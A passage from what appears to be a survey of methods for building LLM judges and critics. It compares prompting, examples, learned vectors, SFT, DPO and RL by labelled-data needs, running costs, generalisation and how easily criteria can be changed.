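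The survey describes SFT as mainly teaching style and structure, and RL as a way to train for qualities such as insight and usefulness. One RL method, Remor, rewards reviews for being critical, relevant and actionable. REVIEWER2 uses one fine-tuned model to list the aspects of a particular paper to examine, and a second to write a review based on that list. It thus combines training with instructions, much as the idea critics did.

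These reviewers differ from the prompted models in size and in many other ways. CriticGPT and ChatGPT had the same prompt, so comparing them is closer to a test of training alone, but that comparison didn't include few-shot prompts. A cleaner experiment would give one current model instructions, examples or fine-tuning based on the same human critiques, and have people check the claims it makes in each case.

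### Tests that resemble the training data

Most of these studies tested trained judges on data from the same source as their training data. Mukherjee and colleagues used different questions for training and testing, and Ai and colleagues used different conversations, so the judges couldn't rely on remembered answers. But the judges could still learn the annotators' habits, or features of how the researchers had built the dataset, as Xu and Gao's fine-tuned judges did.

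Learning annotators' habits is useful if the same people set the standard in practice. A shop may want its judge to apply its own staff's idea of personalisation. Learning those habits becomes a problem when the developer wants the judge to work elsewhere. Prompted judges can also fail on new material, but they haven't been fitted to one dataset, so a test on that dataset is less likely to overstate how well they do on others.

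### Labelled data, running costs and new criteria

Each method requires different work from the developer. The table shows how much human-labelled data the studies above used, though less might have worked.

| Method | Human-labelled data | Extra input for each answer | Changing a criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | The written criteria | Edit the text |
| Examples | Up to 36 scores | The criteria and examples | Replace or relabel examples |
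| Learned vectors | 9,615 rated replies | 32 vectors, usually with a short rubric | Relabel data and retrain |
| SFT | 5,683 scores | Little or none | Relabel data and retrain |
| SFT, then DPO | 5,683 scores and 2,935 comparisons | Little or none | Relabel data and retrain |

A developer can write instructions without labels, but still needs some labels to find out whether the instructions work. With the misread toxicity scale, for example, agreement was far below zero, and even a small set of human ratings would have revealed the problem.

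Training a critic is cheaper than prompting a larger model only if the critic reviews enough answers. Suppose 5,000 human ratings cost $1 each, training costs $200, and the trained model costs one cent less per answer than the larger one. The critic would have to review 520,000 answers to recover the $5,200. That would take less than a week at a company that reviews 100,000 answers a day, but more than 28 years at a magazine that reviews 50 a day. Training can still be worthwhile for the magazine if it makes the verdicts or critiques better.

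Training doesn't have to take much hardware. Ai and colleagues trained their judge on a single data-centre GPU. The labels often cost more than the training, unless they come from experiments or tests the developer would run anyway.

A cheap critic can also save money on the steps that follow its verdict. Bai and colleagues used their critics to provide rewards for a model that proposes new ideas. If at least 13 of a critic's 16 verdicts on an idea agreed, they used the majority verdict as the reward. Otherwise they ran the experiment. Only 36.3% of the ideas needed an experiment, so 10,000 experiments were enough for about 110 rounds of training instead of 40. The model trained this way also proposed better ideas. These figures leave out the cost of running the critic, so the actual saving was smaller.

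Instructions are the easiest to change. Suppose the shop decides that recommending a product because of a customer's age now counts as bias. With instructions, the developer adds a sentence and tests it. With examples, the developer also has to relabel any that approve such a recommendation. With a trained judge, the developer may have to find and correct hundreds of ratings that reflect the old rule, then train the judge again. Adding the new rule to the trained judge's prompt might not be enough, because Huang and colleagues found that several fine-tuned judges often failed to respond to changes in their prompts.

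When a developer switches to a new model, instructions and examples can go straight into its prompt, although wording that helped the old model may not help the new one. Learned vectors and low-rank adapters are fitted to one model, so the developer should expect to train new ones. Vectors also can't be read as criteria, which makes it hard to tell whether they contain an outdated rule.

Retraining is less of a burden when labels arrive automatically. Bai and colleagues updated their critics while an agent was working, using the results of experiments the agent had already run. They showed these results to a copy of the critic and trained the original, which did not see them, to match the copy's word probabilities. This improved the agent's final score on all four tasks and with both sizes of critic they tested. Updating the critics with GRPO, which rewarded only correct verdicts, gave mixed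 results.

The shop has no such automatic results, because only people can decide whether a recommendation is biased. It could start by having staff label a hundred replies and testing a written rule on them. If the judge keeps making the same mistake, the shop can put some of those replies in the prompt as examples and keep the rest for testing. It would then have a baseline for deciding whether to pay for several thousand more labels.
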